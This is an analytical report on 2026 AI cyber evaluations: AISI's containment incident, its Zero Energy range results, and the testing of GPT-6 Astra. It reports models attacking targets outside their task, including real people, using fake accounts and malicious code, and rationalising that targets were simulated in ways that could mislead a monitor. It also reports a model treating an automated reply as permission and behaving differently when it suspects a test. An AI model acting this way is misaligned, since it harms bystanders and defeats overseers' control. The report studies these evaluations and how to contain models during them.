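Mythos 5's invalid justifications all supported the belief that its targets were simulated, and none supported the belief that they were real. AISI calls this motivated reasoning, or reasoning biased towards a conclusion that lets the model carry on, and found it more often in Mythos 5 than in less capable Anthropic models. Confusion alone would probably have produced some mistakes in each direction, but a model that had learned to expect simulations everywhere would also make one-sided errors, even if it was not biased towards finishing the task. A scenario where believing in the simulation gave the model a reason to stop would help distinguish motivated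 reasoning from a learned expectation of simulations.

The targets in these experiments were simulated, so the model's conclusion was correct even when its reasons were bad. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers still treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, though a critic could object that the experiments reveal little about how the model would treat real people. The July incident supports their advice, because in that case the agent also wavered over whether it was in a simulation, and the people it targeted were real. AISI acknowledges that a model's written reasoning can't establish exactly what caused its actions, and that the findings may not apply outside cyber tests.

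Other companies' models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, behaved similarly in AISI's simulations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about why newer models behaved better. The possible reasons are improved training and greater awareness of being tested. If the newer models behaved better because they were more aware of being tested, the improvement may disappear in ordinary use.

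Invalid reasoning can also mislead a monitor. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the July behaviour immediately, but acknowledged that one of its AI monitors would probably have missed it because the model's reasoning made the actions seem justified. Both statements can be true if Anthropic's other monitors would have caught it. A monitor that checks which outside systems an agent contacts is harder to mislead than one that relies on the agent's explanation.

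### Realism and containment

AISI had a good reason to allow internet access. Real attackers download tools and look things up, so a model tested without a connection may do worse than it would when used by an attacker. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that controlled access is sometimes critical because threat scenarios are less realistic without it. That argument is sound, though Irregular has a stake in the question because models had also reached real systems during tests it ran.

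Testers most want to measure a model's ability to find routes nobody planned, but that ability also makes the model more likely to find a route that involves real people. If each run had an independent 9-in-43 chance of an unsanctioned action, a standard set of ten attempts with Mythos 5 would have about a 90% chance of producing at least one, or about 70% at the bottom of the 95% interval. The misconfigured prompts and the contact between agents make these figures rough, but AISI clearly could not have treated the problem as a rare accident and continued testing unchanged.

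AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that the institute could resume most of its testing. With support from the NCSC, it had made the three changes it promised in August:

- **Internet access:** AISI now uses tighter network controls, and staff must justify any access instead of granting it by default.
- **Monitoring:** AISI watches evaluations as they run, so that it can flag or block actions outside the permitted scope.
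- **Test design:** AISI assumes that a capable model may exceed its instructions and limits in advance what it could do. In August it had also promised extra checks that each task can be solved by the intended route.

American guidance followed two weeks later. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes ten voluntary practices from CAISI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. One is to block an agent's network access except to an allowlist of permitted destinations, and to route necessary traffic through a monitored gateway.

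A model confined to an allowlist can use only the outside resources that the testers approved, so its score may underestimate what an attacker with an open connection could achieve. But these controls also make it harder to look up published solutions, which could inflate the score. Overall, the controls could make scores more or less accurate, and the effect may differ between models.

Results are also harder to compare over time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests before the incident and no longer is. A small difference in results between a model tested in June and one tested in October could therefore come from the new controls. AISI could measure this effect by rerunning an older model on the same range under the new controls.

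Live blocking raises the same scoring problem as cheating, because testers have to decide how to count a run that the monitor stopped partway through. They should at least report how many runs it stopped.

Testers also can't safely measure how often attacks that depend on deceiving outsiders would succeed. In a simulation with invented maintainers, they can count how often a model attempts the deception, as Järviniemi and colleagues did, but not how often a real maintainer would believe it. The July incident accidentally provided one real attempt, which failed, but it would be irresponsible to collect more data by letting models try to deceive real people.

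The incident also raises doubts about older results, because AISI had run earlier cyber tests with open internet access and without purpose-built monitoring. In August, AISI said it was auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed.

### Who checked AISI's account

On 4 August, a week after the alert, AISI published a summary and a technical report, which Obsolete says is 35 pages long. In them, AISI identified the models responsible, counted the affected runs and acknowledged its own mistakes. Obsolete compares this favourably with OpenAI's disclosure of its July incident, a disclosure it considered partly an advertisement for the models' hacking ability.

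Outside scrutiny of AISI has been weaker. The institute said in August it intended to work with METR on an independent review and was still settling the scope. Neither organisation appears to have published a review by early December, so METR has no public findings on whether AISI's account is complete or its repairs are adequate.

Outsiders reviewed OpenAI's incident sooner. Redwood Research (2026), an AI safety organisation, reports that its chief scientist and two METR staff members spent six days at OpenAI investigating how OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. They published their findings on 26 August, within about six weeks of the end of the period they reviewed. Their review was also limited, as METR (2026) says that OpenAI set the dates they could examine and that the company's own investigation and planned repairs were out of scope. METR took no payment but used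 roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

Anthropic's October assessment is a partial check on AISI's. The company analysed the incident itself and also reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs. But it mainly investigated its model's behaviour, not AISI's security, and it has a commercial interest in how people judge that model. The NCSC has the expertise to assess AISI's repairs, but it helped with them and is part of the same government.

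AISI was already examining companies' safeguards before its own failed. On 23 July, two days before the behaviour began, it published lessons from attempts to defeat the internal monitors of leading AI companies. Its own cyber ranges had no live monitor at the time. On 12 October it published its view of the technical practices those companies most urgently need. By then it had adopted live monitoring, about a month after Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that Anthropic had restarted outside cyber testing by 31 August with a system that blocks attempts to escape a test and alerts a person.

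The American guidance recommends telling the public about such incidents as early as feasible and having independent outsiders assess the controls. It is voluntary, applies to neither AISI nor its July test, and came out after most of AISI's testing had resumed. AISI did well on disclosure by the guidance's standards, but has not yet published an independent assessment of its new controls.

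## Zero Energy, a hardened network with no planted route

On 1 December 2026, two months after announcing that it could resume most of its testing, AISI published results from its hardest range so far, Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The range's builders tried to secure the network properly and planted no attack path, so a model had to find its own. Two OpenAI models did so in every run they finished.

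### How AISI hardened the network

AISI spent five months building the range with SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its security architecture. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI's technical report, calls the network "threat-modelled", meaning the builders worked out what attacks the company should expect and chose defences to match.

The network has three Active Directory forests, for corporate systems, management and research, according to Help Net Security. A forest is a self-contained set of accounts and permissions, so an intruder who takes over the corporate forest doesn't automatically control the research one. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for their most sensitive work, which makes an infected office computer less likely to expose their passwords. Machines sign or encrypt internal traffic, so an intruder can't easily tamper with it. The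 range also runs endpoint protection, software that watches machines for malicious activity and can block it automatically. AISI's earlier ranges had no defensive tools of this kind.

Each model started on a Kali Linux machine that was connected to the network but had no account in any of the company's domains. Its goal was to recover the password hash of the built-in administrator account in the research domain. A hash is a string calculated from a password. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* describes this one as a reusable credential, so anyone who has it can act as the administrator. AISI told the models the objective but gave them no hints.

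### Testing without an answer key

The builders of The Last Ones knew that their range had a solution, but before the tests nobody knew whether Zero Energy had one. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, relying on another outlet's summary, reports that the NCSC's review found no complete route to the goal. If every model had failed, AISI couldn't have said whether the models were too weak or the network had no usable opening.

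Success is much easier to interpret than failure. The hash is far too long to guess, so one correct submission shows that a route exists and that the model found it. It doesn't show that the model is better than the NCSC's reviewers at finding weaknesses, because reviewing a design is a different task from attacking the finished network for many hours.

Testers cannot give partial credit because there is no list of steps to count. Scoring is all or nothing, as in a capture-the-flag task, so a model that stops just short of the research domain gets the same score as one that never leaves its starting machine. Testers can reconstruct a route from a successful transcript and check how far a weaker model got along it. This would be a rough measure at best, because the weaker model might have been making good progress on a different route.

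In return, AISI avoids a serious objection to its earlier ranges, which guaranteed the attacker a way through and probably contained more openings than any single real network. The models may still have assumed the test had a solution, which would have encouraged them to keep trying. A network without planted weaknesses still has weaknesses, because its software has undiscovered flaws and its builders make mistakes.

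A range like this also makes containment more important. After the July incident, AISI promised extra checks that each task could be solved by the intended route, but Zero Energy has no intended route to check. In some of the July runs, the agents wrongly concluded that no solution existed within the permitted scope, and a model stuck on Zero Energy could easily reach the same conclusion. AISI ran all the tests with the internet off and, according to CursDeGuvernare, monitored the models separately to keep them within the limits of the test.

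### The results

The table gives exact 95% intervals for each model's success rate on this range.

| Model | Runs solved | 95% interval | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 72% to 100% | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | not calculated | no successes | no successes |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Several headlines used that time, including *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The median run took nearly three times as long and used 73.1 million tokens.

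Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run. Leaving this run out is reasonable because the model didn't cause the problem. Counting it as a failure would lower the bottom of the interval from 72% to about 62%, which wouldn't change the conclusion.

GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model from July, failed every attempt. Luck can't plausibly explain the difference, since even three failures compared with GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes would give a *p*-value of about 0.002 (Fisher's exact test). The size of the improvement is harder to judge, because on a pass-or-fail test a slightly better model can succeed every time where the earlier one always failed, if a single obstacle blocked all the earlier model's attempts.

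GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two months apart, had the same success rate, but the newer model took a little over a third of the time and cost about 40% as much. Now that models solve the range every time, speed and cost are the main measures left for comparing the strongest ones.

AISI had not expected models to beat the range this year. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian that it had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer", Engadget reports. De Zoete also said the models got past the defences the first time AISI tested them, according to Diario TI.

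The models also worked in a way AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. The work drew on cryptography and detailed knowledge of operating systems and network protocols. AISI took this as a sign of stronger independent problem-solving. That is probably right, though the earlier ranges also gave models less reason to do original research, because each had a route made of known weaknesses. AISI said the findings support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk, according to ENTER.CO's *Ciberataques con inteligencia artificial*.

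The results don't rank OpenAI's models against those of other companies. AISI has published no Zero Energy result for Claude Mythos Preview, and says only that it expects to test other companies' models in the future. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the tests showed OpenAI's models to be far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. This may well be true, but the published results don't show it.

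### Twelve runs on one network

A model with a success rate of *p* solves all 12 of 12 independent runs with probability *p*^12. That probability is 2.5% when *p* is about 74% (0.025^(1/12)), which is the bottom of the two-sided 95% interval. GPT-6.2 Astra is therefore very reliable on Zero Energy, but more runs on it wouldn't show how the model would do on another hardened company's network.

Suppose testers build *m* networks and run a model *k* times on each. If the networks are a random sample, the variance of the model's average success rate is

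*B*/*m* + *W*/(*mk*),

where *B* measures how much the model's true success rate differs between networks, and *W* measures how much results vary between runs on the same network. Extra runs reduce only the second term. With a single network, *m* is 1 and the whole of *B* remains, even after a thousand runs.

For example, a model might take over half of all hardened networks on every attempt and fail on every attempt against the other half. If testers ran it 12 times on one network picked at random, it would be equally likely to score 12 out of 12 or 0 out of 12. Testers who saw the perfect score might conclude that the model could take over nearly any hardened network, when it would fail against half of them.

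One team designed Zero Energy for testing, so it wasn't randomly drawn from all hardened networks. Even if it had been, GPT-6.2 Astra's result would show only that the model can take over between 2.5% and 100% of them. If AISI had run the model once on each of 12 randomly chosen hardened networks and it had succeeded every time, the lower limit would be 74%.

There is some evidence that the choice of target matters. The security company Irregular tested the older of the two models on its own targets, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* says the model did not succeed against the fully hardened ones. This doesn't contradict AISI's result, because "hardened" can mean very different things, but it is a good reason not to assume that the model would do equally well everywhere.

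Testers do many runs on few networks because runs are cheap, while building a new network takes much more work. Twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost come to about $2,000. At the median speed, they would take about 185 hours one after another, but AISI tested the model over only four days in November, so it must have run several copies of the network at once. If each new network took five months to build, one team would need five years to build 12.

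AISI could get some of the benefit more cheaply by changing its existing network. It could install newer patches or move defences around, then run the models again. The versions would be too similar to count as independent networks, but comparing the results would show which defences stop or slow an attack. A company deciding what to spend money on might find that more useful than another perfect score.

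### Which way the caveats push

The most awkward caveat is a configuration error. AISI meant the models to start outside the protected network and first break into one of its external machines. But a mistake in the router's settings let them reach protected internal services and domain controllers, the servers that manage accounts, directly from their starting machine, though they still had no login credentials. AISI describes this as starting from a position of "assumed compromise". Diario TI reports that AISI's own review had missed the mistake.

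The error made the range easier than AISI intended, so the result is weak evidence of whether the models could break in from outside. The error matters less for judging what they can do once inside, which the earlier ranges also measured. The opening evidently didn't make the rest of the attack easy, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed, presumably on the same misconfigured network. Real companies also make such mistakes, and finding one that the builders missed is part of an attacker's skill.

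Using the error might still count as cheating under CAISI's broad definition. It would not under AISI's narrower one, because attacking the simulated network was the task. Without an intended route, it is hard to say what counts as a shortcut. AISI has a sensible solution. According to Mathur, in the next version of Zero Energy it will strengthen the isolation between parts of the network and test two starting positions, one outside and one inside.

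Two other conditions favoured the models. AISI had turned off virtualization-based security, a group of Windows protections that includes Credential Guard, which keeps login secrets in an isolated part of a computer's memory. These protections worked poorly on the range because its Windows machines were simulated. How much this helped depends on whether the models needed to steal secrets from memory. The machines also lacked patches from September onwards, so they were at least two months out of date when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November. This made the range weaker than a carefully maintained network, but many companies are further behind on patches.

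The lack of a security team probably favoured the models more than either of these. Automated endpoint protection was running, but no person or AI system investigated alerts or responded to the intruder. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that AISI said in April it wanted to simulate environments with both endpoint detection and real-time incident response. Zero Energy still lacks the incident response. Defenders would have had about 15 hours to notice the intruder and shut it out in a median GPT-6.2 Astra run, and more than 42 hours with GPT-6 Astra, so the newer model's speed would matter much more in a defended network than in this test.

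The models' goal was also narrow. They had to obtain one administrator's credential, but they didn't have to find and remove valuable data, stay hidden afterwards or disrupt the company's work. An intruder with that credential could probably do much of this in the research domain, but the test didn't measure whether the models could.

Other differences from real companies could have affected the result in either direction. The network is small, so there was less to search but there were also fewer places for a mistake. It has none of the old, half-forgotten systems that often give intruders a way in. It also lacks real users, who can fall for tricks but can also notice that something is wrong. Zero Energy runs entirely on the company's own premises, whereas AISI says most organisations use cloud services to manage logins and security. A cloud provider may be better at security than the company,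 but a stolen cloud account can open many systems at once. The result is therefore weaker evidence about companies that depend heavily on the cloud, though it is not clearly too high or too low for them.

The test was harder because the models had no internet access, so they couldn't download tools or look up technical documentation the way a real attacker would. AISI also says that a better agent scaffold, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results. The two Astra models already succeed every time, so these changes could only make their attacks faster or cheaper. But GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved the range with these changes, so its failures don't prove that it lacked the ability.

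AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do with them. According to Diario TI, it tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. The released model may behave a little differently, though only a large change would undo 12 successes in 12 runs. OpenAI did not comment on the results, according to the same article.

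Most of the conditions that favoured the models matter mainly to well-run organisations with current patches and a security team that responds quickly. The result probably overstates the danger of a successful attack on these organisations. An organisation with neither defence may be easier to attack than Zero Energy was. AISI calls its results a minimum and says the new behaviour it saw suggests that the models can do more than it has reported. That is fair as a description of the models' skill, but their chances against some real networks may be lower than the results suggest.

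### How the NCSC interpreted the result

The NCSC published its own response on the same day, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). In it, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, warned that advances in AI change the risks for every organisation. He thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could take over some share of British company networks on their own.

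One network can't support that claim statistically. Haigh based it partly on the security practices the NCSC commonly encounters, and said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. If a model can take over Zero Energy, it can probably take over a similar network with weaker defences. This reasoning is sound for companies that resemble Zero Energy and have no one watching for intruders, but not for a company with weaker passwords and an alert security team, which is weaker in one way but stronger in another. Haigh's claim allows for this because it covers only a portion of British company networks.

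Haigh also cautioned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today, and isn't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. According to ENTER.CO, the NCSC expects such attacks to be detectable, provided defenders respond in time. Detection seems likely for an attack that lasts many hours, but AISI hasn't tested this, since nobody was trying to detect the models on Zero Energy.

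The NCSC's forecast about open-weight models is less certain. Citing AISI, Haigh noted that they trail the leading closed models by four to six months, and concluded that open models will probably gain abilities like those of the Astra models during 2027. GPT-6 Astra was released in September, so that lag would end between January and March, and a forecast covering the whole year leaves room for delay. That room may be needed, because in July AISI put the lag at four to seven months and warned that this might not hold for the most recent jumps in capability. GLM-5.3 was also well behind GPT-6 Astra in Irregular's tests of long attacks, which are closer than exploit writing to what Zero Energy measures.

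Haigh advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Haigh also advised them to remove unnecessary internet access, watch continuously for intruders, and replace or take offline any old systems they can't patch or monitor. Where systems must stay exposed, the advice was to patch them within hours. Haigh acknowledged that these measures are not new, only more urgent. They also protect against human attackers, so the advice holds however far the result generalises.

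## GPT-6 Astra as assessed by its developer, a private tester and AISI

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the older of the two models that took over Zero Energy, on 3 September 2026, almost three months before AISI published that result. By the end of September, OpenAI, the security company Irregular and AISI had all published findings about the model, which makes it a good case for comparing a developer's account with outside tests. OpenAI and Irregular both found a large jump in hacking ability, though OpenAI's assessment was more severe. OpenAI's tests and AISI's gave opposing results on whether the model stays within its limits.

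### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the company's policy for tracking dangerous abilities and deciding what safeguards they require. Critical is the level above High. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, the company said Astra was the first model it had placed at that level. A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

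- **Exploits:** without human help, it can find unknown flaws and build working exploits for them, at every level of severity, in "many hardened real-world critical systems".
- **Whole attacks:** given only a general goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

Neither condition includes a number, so OpenAI has to decide what counts as "many" or "hardened".

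The most widely reported evidence was Astra's score of 100% on ExploitBench, the exploit-writing test that AISI and CAISI had used on Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI gave each model five attempts at each of the 41 flaws and awarded full marks for a flaw if any attempt achieved arbitrary code execution. A model with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would therefore have a 27% chance of a perfect score ((1 − 0.5^5)^41). Astra's success rate per attempt is probably higher than 50%, because it also scored 100% at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested.

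Astra's perfect score may be partly due to memory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one task in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and succeeded with that. In response, OpenAI built an internal version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra again achieved code execution far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. This is better evidence of skill than the perfect score, although outsiders can't rerun an internal test.

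OpenAI's security experts also had Astra try to attack a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised for safety and checked the results, but weren't allowed to offer ideas or direct the research. Astra had web access and could run up to 64 subagents, or copies working in parallel. It produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. The finished attack escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control within 12 hours.

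The Critical rating went somewhat beyond the public evidence. One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" systems, and OpenAI published little evidence that Astra could carry out a whole attack on a hardened network. A developer should err toward the higher rating, and OpenAI made a sacrifice by delaying parts of Astra's development and release. The rating also advertises how capable the model is, but OpenAI could have got most of that publicity from the benchmark scores alone.

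### What OpenAI added before release

OpenAI's new safeguards cover both malicious users and harmful actions that the model takes on its own. On a set of adversarial cyber requests, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A new monitor checks the model's reasoning and actions and can pause or end a conversation. OpenAI acknowledges that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes, because it runs while the model is working.

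The company also restricted who can use the model for advanced security work. With the default safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that shows a flaw can be exploited. With Daybreak Blue, an access level for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. OpenAI's published exploit-writing results reflect Daybreak Blue access, so they greatly overstate what an ordinary customer could get Astra to do without defeating its safeguards.

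Four private companies looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. Neither Irregular nor AISI has published a test of Astra's safeguards. OpenAI's leadership judged the safeguards sufficient based on an internal report, and the company published only a summary of it. The public therefore has much less independent evidence about the safeguards than about the model's abilities.

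### Irregular's tests on real products

Irregular's main test, FrontierCyber, uses current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Each of its 226 challenges has an objective that testers can verify, but Irregular doesn't plant flaws or prepare a route to the objective. Some challenges require the model to discover a new flaw, while in others it can succeed by exploiting a known one in a realistic setup. Irregular groups the challenges by expected difficulty.

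| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All challenges | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |

The overall improvement is far too large to be chance. The difficulty labels are less convincing. Difficulty is hard to predict when nobody knows the solution, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, while Astra did better on Hard than on Medium.

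There are only seven Elite challenges. If Astra had a 39% chance of solving each one, as on the Hard challenges, it would fail all seven about 3% of the time, so the Elite challenges are probably harder. But seven failures are also compatible with a true success rate as high as 35% (the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval).

Average success on Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios rose from 27% to 59%, but the score on its tests of evading detection rose only from 51% to 52%. The evasion tests are part of a suite of only 22 short tasks, so a small improvement could have gone unnoticed. Still, they are among the few public measurements of this skill, and they give no sign that Astra became stealthier as it became better at breaking in.

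Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Irregular didn't define "fully hardened", though one of its examples suggests what the phrase may mean. Astra found a new flaw in a common browser and used it to run code, but Irregular had turned off the browser's content sandbox. A complete attack would have needed a second exploit to escape the sandbox.

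OpenAI reported such an escape in its own browser test, so anyone who had read only Irregular's report would have underestimated what Astra could do to a browser. The two companies may have tested different browsers, and Irregular's tests had no public internet access, while OpenAI's experts gave Astra the web, dozens of subagents and more than 40 hours. A developer can usually use more computing power than an outside tester and knows its model better, so its tests may find abilities that an outside test misses.

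OpenAI evidently arranged Irregular's tests or at least cooperated closely. Irregular says it "worked with OpenAI" and praises the company's commitment to testing, and OpenAI summarized the results in its system card. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) calls Irregular OpenAI's "third-party safety partner". Neither Irregular's report nor the system card discloses who paid, whereas METR disclosed its terms when it reviewed OpenAI's July incident. A payment wouldn't make Irregular's scores wrong, and the direction of any bias is hard to predict, because a high score both raises alarm about a model and advertises it.

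### What AISI tested before release

While preparing the release, OpenAI said it would work with government agencies to test the model's capabilities. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes its agreements with AISI and CAISI as voluntary. The system card's main account of Astra includes no government measurement of its hacking ability. AISI had paused its most dangerous cyber tests after its own incident in July, which probably explains why it contributed no range result. It instead tested how easily people could monitor the model's reasoning and whether the model would stay within the limits of a task.

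AISI's monitoring results matter for cyber ranges because live monitors often rely on a model's written reasoning. Without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems with a time horizon of about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. When told to follow a rule about the form or content of its reasoning, Astra complied 93% of the time, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had intended to monitor its own tests using summaries of the reasoning, but OpenAI's interface often failed to supply them, and up to 80% were missing in long simulated cyber runs. AISI didn't have time to finish testing whether Astra could evade a monitor while working as an agent, and it didn't claim that Astra could.

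AISI tested whether Astra would stay within its limits by simulating a supply-chain attack like the one in July. It gave Astra a difficult cyber challenge where earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other language models simulated the network, the websites and the people, so Astra couldn't reach any real system. AISI switched off the cyber safeguards, which would probably have blocked much of the behaviour, according to *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026).

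When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When AISI spelled out the scope more clearly, this fell to 2 of 500 (0.4%). Clear instructions evidently help, but they aren't enough for a test with real internet access. At a rate of 0.4%, there would be a 39% chance of at least one such attack in 122 runs, the number in AISI's July test.

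AISI's fuller results, which compared three OpenAI models, came out on 28 September. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra's 29.2% is higher than the system card's 12%, perhaps because AISI used different scenarios or counted different behaviour. The ranking is more informative than either percentage, because AISI designed the scenarios to tempt the models.

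Astra was more likely to attack than the older models, but it also often asked for permission first, which they never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

The main reason for doubt is that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes spotted real errors in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly concluded that its surroundings are simulated, the results are much weaker evidence of danger outside a test. But AISI pointed out that models from another company had wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before attacking. Järviniemi and colleagues also found the behaviour in models from other developers.

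### Opposite findings about the same behaviour

OpenAI had reported that Astra improved in an area where AISI found it had got worse. After its agents hacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built a test from very difficult hacking tasks and planted a tempting second target in the surrounding infrastructure, which the model was not supposed to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked that target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. These tests also ran without cyber safeguards.

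Both findings can be true because the forbidden target in OpenAI's test was a service next to the task, while in AISI's it was somebody else's software project on the simulated internet. OpenAI says it didn't train Astra on this particular test, but its training does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. Astra may have learned to leave nearby infrastructure alone without learning a general rule about other people's property. Greater skill could also explain part of AISI's result, since a supply-chain attack has many steps and a weaker model may fail partway. Skill is unlikely to explain all of it, because AISI found that Astra also carried out other kinds of forbidden activity more often than the older models.

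OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times with Astra and 73 times with GPT-5.6 Sol. These tasks are much closer to what most customers do than a hacking challenge that keeps going wrong, so Astra may well be better behaved on average and still be worse in a long, frustrating cyber test. In an update to the system card six days after release, OpenAI stressed that finding no failures in its tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings, a point AISI's simulations illustrate.

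### What readers learned, and when

In its launch announcement, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model, citing the test based on the Hugging Face incident as evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol's figure on that test ranges from 48% to almost 60% across OpenAI's documents, but Astra's is always zero. Gooding writes in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the announcement left out independent findings that appear in the system card.

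The system card opens with a seven-point safety overview, which states that Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope but doesn't mention the supply-chain attacks. A much later section gives AISI's counts and examples of the attacks in detail, but doesn't compare Astra with earlier models. Readers learned that Astra attacked more often than GPT-5.6 Sol only 25 days after release, when AISI published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. AISI may not have finished the comparison in time for the system card.

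OpenAI deserves credit for publishing AISI's unfavourable counts on the day of release, and for warning in the overview that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. But most people who read the announcement will not have read the long technical document containing those counts, so they saw only OpenAI's own, more favourable test.

| | OpenAI | Irregular | AISI, September |
|---|---|---|---|
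| Version tested | Exploit-writing results with Daybreak Blue access | Not stated | Pre-release version, with access to its full reasoning |
| Safeguards | Reduced or off in the main cyber tests | Not stated | Cyber safeguards off |
| Targets | Known and unknown flaws in real software; planted targets | Real software and hardware; multi-stage scenarios | Simulated software projects and their maintainers |
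| Who designed the tests | OpenAI and academic benchmark builders | Irregular | AISI |
| Published | 1 and 3 September | September, with a summary in the system card | System card on 3 September; own results on 28 September |

OpenAI and Irregular used mostly different tests, and both found that Astra could discover and exploit unknown flaws in real products, so the finding is fairly reliable. AISI chose a different question, and the answer was less flattering to OpenAI.

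### Hardened targets in September and December

In September, Irregular saw no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets. By December, the same model had repeatedly taken over AISI's hardened network, so the difference isn't due to a newer model.

The kind of target is a better explanation. Many of Irregular's targets were single products, such as a browser or a phone, from which thousands of engineers may have spent years removing flaws. Zero Energy is a network of many machines and services, and an intruder can look for the weakest one. Suppose a model could break only 5% of well-protected components. In a network of 30 such components with independent weaknesses, it would find at least one opening 79% of the time (1 − 0.95^30). The figure is only illustrative, because a real attack usually needs several openings that lead to one another, but it shows how a model that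 usually fails against single products could still do well against a network.

If Irregular reserved "fully hardened" for targets with every normal protection working, Zero Energy wouldn't have qualified, because it had a router error and disabled Windows protections.

The time allowed may also have mattered. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took more than 42 hours, about as long as OpenAI's browser attack. Irregular doesn't report how long it let the model work, and a shorter limit could have ended some runs before they succeeded. Irregular's multi-stage scenarios resemble a network attack more closely than FrontierCyber does. They were already a better guide to the December result, since Astra had solved nine of the ten at least once.

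The December result also fills a gap in OpenAI's case for the Critical rating, because the company's best evidence in September was about finding flaws and writing exploits. Zero Energy comes close to testing the framework's condition about whole attacks, although the router error and the lack of human defenders make it debatable how hardened the target was.

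## What range results say about attacks on real organisations

A model that takes over Zero Energy every time won't necessarily succeed against real companies, because a real attack depends on several conditions that range designers assume or leave out.

| Condition for a successful attack | How AISI's ranges treat it |
|---|---|
| The model can get from a foothold to its goal | Test it directly |
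| The real network is no harder than the range | Assume it, though the builders aim for realism |
| The attacker gets initial access | Mostly assume it |
| The attack outpaces active defenders | Don't test it |
| The attacker can use the model without effective safeguards | Assume it, because AISI turns the safeguards off |
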